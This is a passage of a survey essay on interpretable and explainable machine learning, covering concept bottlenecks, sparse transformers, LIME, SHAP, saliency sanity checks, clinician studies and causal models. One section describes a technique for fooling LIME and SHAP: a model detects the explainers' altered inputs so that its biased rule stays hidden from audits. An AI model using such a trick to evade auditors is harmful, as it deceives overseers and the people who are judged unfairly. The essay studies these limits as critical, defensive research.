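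Rudin's reply would rest on her distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works. The age curve shows exactly how the model scores age, even if a reader draws the wrong conclusion about ageing. A black box trained on the same records may contain the same jumps, but nobody would see them and ask why. Such questions can be useful. For example, the odd shape of the heart-rate graph led the researchers to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the dataset used zero for both normal and missing values.

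This is a good defence of readable models as a way to find errors, but it does not fully answer London's worry about what people do after reading them. A doctor who sees that low blood pressure raises the score may try to raise the patient's blood pressure, which a doctor who sees only the score would have no reason to do. Only experiments with real users, of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed, could show whether the errors readers catch outweigh the ones they make.

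### Concepts between the pixels and the answer

For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head, and add up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks from which researchers built them. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so the user can see which parts it matched but not why.

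Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, use concepts with names. One network g turns the image x into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and a second, usually much simpler model f predicts the answer from those scores alone:

answer = f(g(x))

One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to sort 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The researchers trained the two parts in three ways.

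| Training | Knees: typical error in grade | Birds: share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Both parts together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| g first, then f on g's scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| g and f separately, f on the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on the bird images by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Concepts also let a radiologist correct the model. If it scores a smudge as a bone spur, she can change that score and get a new grade. Simulated corrections like this improved accuracy substantially.

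Only the second step is readable, however, and only if the scores measure the concepts they are named after. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with handwritten digits. They gave a model two concepts, "is it a 4" and "is it a 5", and had it classify digits as odd or even in a collection with no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts is "no" for every image, so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The score for "is it a 4" varies with how much a digit resembles a 4, so it carries information about the digit's shape, which the second step used.

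Researchers call this leakage. It occurred even though Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept network before introducing the odd-or-even task. In their other experiments, neither adding spare units for missing concepts nor removing correlations between concepts prevented leakage. Replacing scores with yes-or-no values may not prevent leakage either, because even meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about the image.

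Leakage is hard to notice because it does not lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", so someone reading the model would believe it relied on age.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" may fail to recognise reptiles unless the information gets through in some other way. With suitable training, a leaky model can remain accurate and still respond properly when a user corrects its concepts. That is a good defence of leaky models as tools for experts, but Rudin wants people to be able to check the whole decision rule,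 and they cannot check unlabelled information. Espinosa Zarlenga answers that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either if its concepts are incomplete. The difficulty then comes from the incomplete list, and a longer list might reduce it.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of labelled concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, just before it produces each word. Users can see how much each concept contributed to a word and can strengthen or weaken concepts. The penalty for adding the layer stayed small and did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

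This is the best evidence against the assumption that readable language models must be weak. But the concept layer comes after the main network, which remains an opaque transformer (the standard design for language models). A user can see that a medical concept made a word more likely, but not how the network determined that the concept applied. Part of the prediction also goes through an unlabeled channel, which carries whatever information the concepts leave out.

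### Networks with few connections

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the main network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on computer code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. They gradually kept fewer weights until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A unit with few connections is less able to combine several jobs. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit, or group of connected units, that could do the task with every other unit held at its average activation. At equal performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks.

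One circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. One unit detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers used this rule to predict that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model did make this error, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Advocates of readable models hope that people can read a network's rules and predict failures like this one before seeing them.

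These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists both problems.

Small circuits can also be misleading. Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, and tested whether those circuits work the way the full model does. In one task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with the right pronoun, here "her". Every example used to find the circuits paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by ignoring Rita and choosing the pronoun that does not fit Leo.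 Many circuits did this, and they failed when both people were of the same sex. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have been using a different rule. Drori attributes the mismatch to the method used to find the circuits rather than to sparse training.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid that search by examining one weight at a time. They remove the weight, have a language model describe the texts in which its removal makes a difference, and test the description on new text. They found reliable descriptions for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that passes the test.

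Limiting how many units are active at once, instead of how many weights exist, may take less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 units in each layer's main processing block are active for any given word. Given a short description of a unit, a language model predicted whether a text would activate it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that was equally good at the stories and 50% by chance. Within the range they tested, making activity eight times sparser required only about 2.3 times as many units to maintain performance, but nobody knows whether that ratio would hold for models that handle more than simple stories.

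Gao and colleagues have also tried to use sparse models to read ordinary ones. They train a sparse network alongside an existing dense network, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. Doing this for everything a frontier model can do would take too much compute, so they propose training bridged models only on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception.

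## The view that a black box can be explained afterwards

Sparse networks are still small, and a concept layer does not explain the network beneath it, so neither helps someone who must rely on a large network already in use. Post hoc methods explain such a network's output from outside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that such a method should treat every model as a black box so that it works on any model, including ones nobody has invented yet. They add that a readable model with five to ten input variables, which Rudin might use instead, is unsuitable for text.

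These methods answer narrower questions than "Why did the model give this answer?" Much of the dispute about them comes from users mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another.

### A simple formula around one case

The method of Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), explains one prediction by altering the input many times, recording the model's output each time, and fitting a simple formula to the results. Suppose a classifier sorts messages from two internet discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. A message contains the words "Posting" and "church", and deleting words changes the output as follows (the figures are invented):

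| Words left in the message | Probability of "atheism" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.80 |
| "Posting" only | 0.90 |
| "church" only | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

The formula 0.30 + 0.60 × "Posting" − 0.10 × "church" reproduces all four outputs if a word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent. It shows that the classifier relies mainly on "Posting" here.

A message of 100 different words has more than 10³⁰ shortened versions, so LIME samples a few thousand and gives more weight to those closest to the original. If f is the black box, g the simple formula and π(z) the weight of version z, LIME picks the g that minimises

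Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), summed over the sampled versions z

where Ω is a penalty on complexity, such as a ban on formulas with more than ten words. For photographs, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. Explaining one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, and a large image network took about ten minutes.

The formula fits badly if the effect of one word depends on which others are present. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled versions and reporting it to the user. An explanation may also be unable to express what the model relies on. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" relies on the tint of the whole picture, which greying out patches will not reveal. The explanation also varies with choices unrelated to the model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traces part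 of the uncertainty in LIME's explanations to its random sampling. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* questions how anyone can tell which settings are correct when nobody has defined what the explanation should achieve.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

LIME's weights need not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted shares that do, and took them from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Their method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the input variables one at a time. Each variable gets credit for the change that follows when it is revealed. The change depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders:

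φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S without variable i

Here φᵢ is the share of variable i, M is the number of variables, |S| is the number of variables in the set S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the values of the variables in S are known. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to divide a prediction that meets three conditions. The shares and the overall average prediction must add up to the prediction, a missing variable must get a share of zero, and a variable's share must not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

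A hypothetical model predicts a worker's radiation dose by multiplying hours of exposure by the dose rate. For a worker exposed for 4 hours at a rate of 3, it predicts 12. Across all workers, exposure averages 1 hour and the dose rate averages 2, and the two are independent.

| Known values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Hours | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Rate | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Both | 4 × 3 = 12 |

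Hours add 8 − 2 = 6 if they come first and 12 − 3 = 9 if they come second, so their share is the average, 7.5. The rate adds 1 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 2.5. The shares add up to 10, the difference between this worker's 12 and the average of 2.

The shares depend on the comparison group. Among colleagues who also average 4 hours, at a rate of 2, the average prediction is 8, and knowing this worker's hours doesn't change it. Hours then get a share of 0 and the rate gets 4, even though one more hour would still raise the prediction by 3. The zero share means only that the worker's hours do not differ from the group's average.

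With 30 variables, the exact formula requires more than a billion combinations, so software estimates the shares from a sample of them. It also commonly treats the variables as independent and fills in unknown values from other records. This can create impossible records, such as an eight-year-old with a mortgage, and the explanation then depends partly on the model's output for them.

### Gradients

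Neural networks allow a faster method. The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score S changes when the input value xᵢ changes slightly. A saliency map displays the gradient for every pixel of a picture, so it is brightest where a slight change would affect the score most. One backward pass through the network, like those used in training, computes the whole map. But the map applies only to that exact picture, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

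Gradients also fail when a score has levelled off. Suppose a score equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 without x. Integrated gradients, another common method, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b, such as a black picture, to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

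With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

Applied to the worker's predicted dose of 12, the methods give these results:

| Method | Hours | Dose rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 12 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients from the average worker | 7.5 | 2.5 |
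| SHAP, all workers | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| SHAP, colleagues who average 4 hours | 0 | 4 |

Every row is correct. The gradient measures the effect of one more unit, while SHAP shows what sets this worker apart from a group. A safety officer deciding whether to cut hours or shielding costs could reach opposite conclusions from two correct explanations of a model with a single multiplication.

### The smallest change that alters the answer

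In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which assign no weights at all. They state a small change to the input that would have led to a different output, such as "with an income of $45,000, you would have got the loan". To find one, a program searches for an input x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, d measures how far x′ is from the real input x, and λ is large enough to bring the output close to y′.

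Suppose the radiation model flags any dose above 9. Cutting either the hours from 4 to 3 or the rate from 3 to 2.25 would lower the prediction to 9. The distance d usually divides each change by how much the variable typically varies. If hours vary by about 2 and rates by about 0.25, the distance is 0.5 for the change in hours and 3 for the change in rate. The change in hours has the smaller distance, so the explanation is "with 3 hours, the model would not have flagged you".

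A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would change the model's output. Anyone with access to the model can verify this by running it once on the changed input, which is an advantage over the other explanation methods. But the change identified depends on how the developer measures distance between inputs, and other changes may work equally well. The explanation also describes the model's behavior, not the effects of making the change in real life. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also shortens her time with her current employer, which may make the model more likely to reject her.

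### Spurious cues that explanations have exposed

The best argument for these methods is that they have found faults that accuracy figures did not show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an opaque classifier on real messages from the two discussion groups, and it correctly classified 94% of held-out messages. LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

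The researchers then collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of these, barely better than guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the held-back messages but 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the held-back messages would have picked the worse model. Most laypeople who compared explanations of each model's predictions on a few messages picked the better model. Other laypeople read the explanations and marked words for deletion. After three rounds, each with new people who spent an average of 3.6 minutes on the task, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages.

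In a smaller experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

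The newsgroup case is more convincing because nobody had planted the fault and, according to the paper, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same problem. In both cases, though, LIME could display the cue, a word or an image patch, and an ordinary person could recognise it as irrelevant. An explanation that highlights a patch of lung on an X-ray is harder to judge, because the model may be using either signs of disease or an artefact of the scanner in the same place.

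### Testing explanations against the model

A plausible explanation may still misrepresent how a model made its prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which words each prediction used, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. Researchers don't have this information for a deep network, so they have instead tested explanations using changes that should or should not affect them.

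Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested explanation methods with a change that should not affect the explanations. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, with 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same output for every image. Their gradient maps were also identical, but gradient times input gave different maps, because it multiplies the gradient of a black pixel by 0 in one network and by −1 in the other. Integrated gradients gave different maps when the baseline was zero and the same maps when it was a black image. When the researchers shifted the pixels by a checkerboard image instead of a constant, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients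 maps for every baseline they tried.

Choosing the right baseline for each network works for pictures, because people can see that zero means black in one network and white in the other. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a bad choice is much harder to notice for sound or text.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps, which should have changed a great deal. The maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which maps the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced practically the same maps. A method that gives the same output for a trained network and a random one cannot help anyone debug the trained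 network.

They also trained networks on pictures of digits with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but does no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation.

After several layers were given random weights, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although its pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outline to the multiplication by the input, which copies the bird's shape into the map whatever the network does. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation, because without the multiplication, integrated gradients and every other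 method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

Developers of new methods still use the test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows only that a map depends on the weights. A map could change completely when the weights change and still misrepresent what the trained network computed.

### A biased model that looks fair

LIME and SHAP query the model on altered inputs, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer can exploit this. They observed that altered records look different from real ones, and trained a detector to tell them apart. Their classifier then has two parts:

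e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

The model applies the biased rule f, which decides by race or gender alone, to real people. It applies ψ, which uses only harmless variables, to most of the altered records that LIME and SHAP submit.

The researchers tested the attack on data about 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often the attack moved the top rank from race or gender to a single harmless variable.

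| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% |
| German loans | 91% | 85% |

In one COMPAS explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0. The classifiers built to fool LIME agreed with the biased rule on every held-out record. Those built to fool SHAP agreed with it on 75% to 91% of them, so hiding the bias from SHAP also removed some of it.

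An auditor who changed only the race on real records would probably have caught most of these classifiers, because the altered records would still look real. But the auditor would first have to suspect that the classifier used race, a limitation shared by the surname test for the Indian loan model.

The result also matters for honest developers. Many altered records fall in regions with no training data, where the model's behaviour is unconstrained. An explanation computed from these records can therefore describe behaviour that no real person will ever encounter.

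### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy supported the denial according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

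The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS records, which have only seven input variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

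The radiation example shows that methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, but users often handle such disagreements poorly. In a second study, 86% of responses indicated that people either relied on a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model, so their agreement is not evidence about what the model computes.

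### Proofs of what attributions cannot reveal

A user who learns that her income counted against her may want to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attribution methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each variable, the attribution for a variable depends only on that variable's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

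The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the variable can take a continuous range of values around the case, and that the baseline includes some values just outside the range the user asks about. The second is that, for each of the two behaviors the user wants to tell apart, the set of possible models includes ones that behave that way inside the range and are piecewise linear, with at most two pieces, outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

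Let sensitivity be the lowest probability with which a user detects that more income lowers the score, over all models where it does. Let specificity be the lowest probability of correctly concluding that it raises the score, over all models where it does. Then for any rule based on the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

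The reason is easiest to see in a model whose only input is income. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal f(x), the applicant's score, minus the average score. Suppose two models each give her a score of 60% and have an average score of 50%. Both attribute 10 percentage points to income, even if one model's score rises with income near hers and the other's falls. Changing a model's output for distant incomes changes its average score, so the attribution can take any value while the model stays the same near her income. Linearity extends the argument to models with many variables.

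This is a worst-case result, and training does not produce arbitrary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions revealed which direction of change in a variable would raise the output, and whether they revealed if the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. The image result matters less because the test concerned single pixels, which users rarely ask about.

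Medical researchers have also made this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. As the example of the worker whose hours got a share of zero shows, a value near zero does not imply that there was no effect.

They recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and an auditor wants to know whether it changes by ε anywhere within a distance δ. With n random queries there are no false alarms, and the chance of detecting such a change is at least

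1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The approach requires a known limit L on how steeply the output can change. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance for one variable. For ten pixels that may act together, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, it takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the approach is much better for testing a specific suspicion than for a general search.

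*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when input variables are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a table records height in both centimetres and inches. One training run may produce a model that uses centimetres, and another an equally accurate model that uses inches. A faithful ranking has to put a different variable first for each model, while a stable one has to give the same order for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two variables unranked, which makes it incomplete. A company that retrains its model every month could therefore report a new "main reason" for the same decision each time, although its predictions had hardly changed.

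### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation makes a system safer only if it leads people to act better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used two or eight input variables. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the model's formula. Two of the 12 apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

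People who saw the two-variable formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely than others did. People who saw a formula were also less likely to correct the two bad predictions. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the difference almost disappeared.

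The formula in this study was the model itself, a weighted sum, so the result is evidence about readable models as much as about post hoc explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked for this kind of experiment, and its result went against the assumption that seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. But the participants were laypeople looking at one case at a time, rather than experts auditing a model before its release, as Caruana's team had.

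In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people work on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as they were. Working with the AI improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Some then received advice from a deliberately biased model, which for example favoured pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points with the biased advice alone and by 9.1 points when a heat map accompanied it, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance. The heat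 maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, the kind of warning that explanations are meant to provide.

More recent evidence is not much more encouraging. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than LIME's, but they were not clinicians, and greater trust does not help when the model is wrong.

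Some studies do report better decisions with explanations. One from 2024, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, showed participants only correct advice. If explanations simply make people agree with advice more often, as Bansal and colleagues found, they would raise accuracy in such a study but lower it whenever the advice was wrong.

### What an explanation can certify

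Defenders reply that critics often judge explanations by purposes they weren't designed for. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as one signal to use alongside debugging and validation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* says that anyone who offers a post hoc method should state a clear objective and show that the method achieves it, and Bilodeau and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their theorem. By this standard, LIME did well in the newsgroup experiment, where the task was to pick the classifier that would work better on new pages, but heat maps did badly in the experiment where clinicians had to notice bias.

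The reply is right, but it limits what an explanation can be claimed to show. A counterfactual explanation shows that one particular change would alter one particular output, which can be proved by running the model. Repeated queries can show, to a stated probability, that an output hardly depends on a variable within a certain range. An attribution shows neither, but it can suggest something to check. For example, when LIME points to "Posting", a developer can delete the word from a few hundred messages to see whether the answers change. The same caution applies to a language model's explanation of its own answer.

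Explanations of single cases can also miss rare faults, just as testing can. If a model applies a dangerous rule to one patient in 1,000, a doctor who reads explanations for 100 randomly chosen patients has less than a 10% chance of seeing the rule, however faithful the explanations are. Ribeiro and colleagues address this with a procedure that selects a varied set of cases for people to read. The procedure chooses from cases the developer already has, so it cannot reveal a rule that applies only to patients unlike any of them.

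## The view that safe models must represent causes

Post hoc explanations describe how a model behaves, but they do not show what would happen in the world if someone acted on them. Predicting that requires knowing what causes what. Some researchers think the models themselves need this knowledge, both to give useful advice and to keep working when conditions change. On this view, a model that has learned only correlations is unsafe even if people can understand how it works and its confidence is calibrated, because a correlation alone does not show whether it will last.

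### Three levels of question

The best-known advocate of this view is the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. Association is about what one observation indicates about another, such as what a symptom reveals about a disease. Intervention is about what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactual questions look back at a particular case and ask whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. Pearl writes the first two as

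P(y | x) and P(y | do(x))

where "do" means that somebody sets x instead of observing it.

Pearl argues that we cannot in general answer questions on one level using only data from the level below. A shop's sales records include weeks when the price was high, but it was high for some reason, and customers may react differently if the owner simply doubles it. Pearl places deep learning on the first level, however large the network, as long as the loss it minimises depends only on observed data.

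### A treatment that looks harmful

An example from an invented hospital shows why. A structural causal model is a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its causes and on chance. In the hospital's model, z is 1 for patients who arrive severely ill, x is 1 for those who go to intensive care, and y is 1 for those who die. Each variable is otherwise 0. The numbers u₁, u₂ and u₃ are independent, random and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

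z ← 1 if u₁ < 0.5

x ← 1 if u₂ < 0.2 + 0.6z

y ← 1 if u₃ < 0.15 + 0.25z − 0.10x

In words, half the patients are severely ill, doctors send 80% of these and 20% of the others to intensive care, and intensive care lowers everyone's risk of death by 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, the expected deaths are:

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
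| Mildly ill | 5 of 100 (5%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| All | 125 of 500 (25%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Intensive care helps both severely and mildly ill patients, yet patients who receive it die more often overall than those who don't, because most of them were already severely ill. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. Sending everyone to intensive care means replacing the second equation with x ← 1, so that severity no longer affects who goes there. Pearl's formula for the result averages over severity as it occurs among all patients:

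P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over the values of z

Averaged over the two equal groups of patients, the death rate would be 17.5% if everyone received intensive care (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5%) and 27.5% if no one did (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15%). Intensive care therefore lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points, although the observed rate is 5 points higher in intensive care (25%) than in other wards (20%). A network that predicted death from the type of ward alone would give these observed rates and be perfectly calibrated. But an administrator who closed the intensive care unit because of these predictions would raise the hospital's death rate from 22.5% to 27.5%.

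The table alone does not justify the formula. Suppose that the hospital recorded severity on the second day, and that intensive care itself had made some patients worse, perhaps through infections. This model can produce the same table, but under it intensive care raises the death rate from 20% to 25%. More records would not help, because both models predict the same proportions however many records there are. Pearl concedes that in an example of this form the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions, so the answer depends entirely on them. A trial that assigned patients to wards at random would show whether intensive care raises the death rate.

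Even a trial cannot settle every question on the third level. Suppose a severely ill patient died on an ordinary ward. The equations imply that his u₃ was below 0.40, and that he would also have died in intensive care if it was below 0.30. The chance that intensive care would have saved him is therefore 25%. In a rival model, chance works separately on each ward, so his death on one does not change his probability of surviving on the other, and the chance that intensive care would have saved him is 70%. Both models predict the same result for every possible trial, since nobody can treat the same patient twice. Pearl notes that a civil court asks whether the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's action. By that test, the hospital would be liable under the second model but not under the first.

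### Which shifts a causal predictor survives

Pearl also holds that a model cannot be robust to changing conditions unless it represents causes. The reasoning is that a prediction from causes relies only on the mechanism that produces the outcome, and that mechanism may stay the same while everything around it changes.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give equations that also fit a river. Rain x₁ raises the water level y, and a gauge reading x₂ reflects the level:

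x₁ ← noise with variance 10

y ← x₁ + noise with variance 10

x₂ ← y + noise with variance 1

The best linear prediction of the level from rain (x₁) and the gauge reading (x₂) is 0.09x₁ + 0.91x₂, with an average squared error of 0.91. Rain alone gives an error of 10. A developer who compared the two on held-out data would choose the first. But if the gauge sticks at 100, that prediction will be about 91 units too high on average, while the error of the prediction from rain will still be 10. The causal predictor is much like the safety reserves of Varshney and Alemzadeh, in that it gives up some accuracy in normal operation to limit the harm when something breaks.

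According to Arjovsky and colleagues, such a predictor still works if the causes take on a new distribution and their effects behave in any way, as long as the average outcome for given values of its direct causes stays the same. A new dam would violate this condition because it changes how rain affects the water level. So would a change in an unrecorded cause, such as melting snow. Rainfall far above anything in the records is also a problem unless the developer knows the shape of the relationship beyond the recorded range.

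Unrecorded causes are the most serious of these gaps. In the pneumonia data, asthma arguably did cause survival, because it led to prompt care. If nobody had recorded that care, a developer who kept only causal variables could still have kept asthma and the dangerous rule based on it.

### Learning what stays the same

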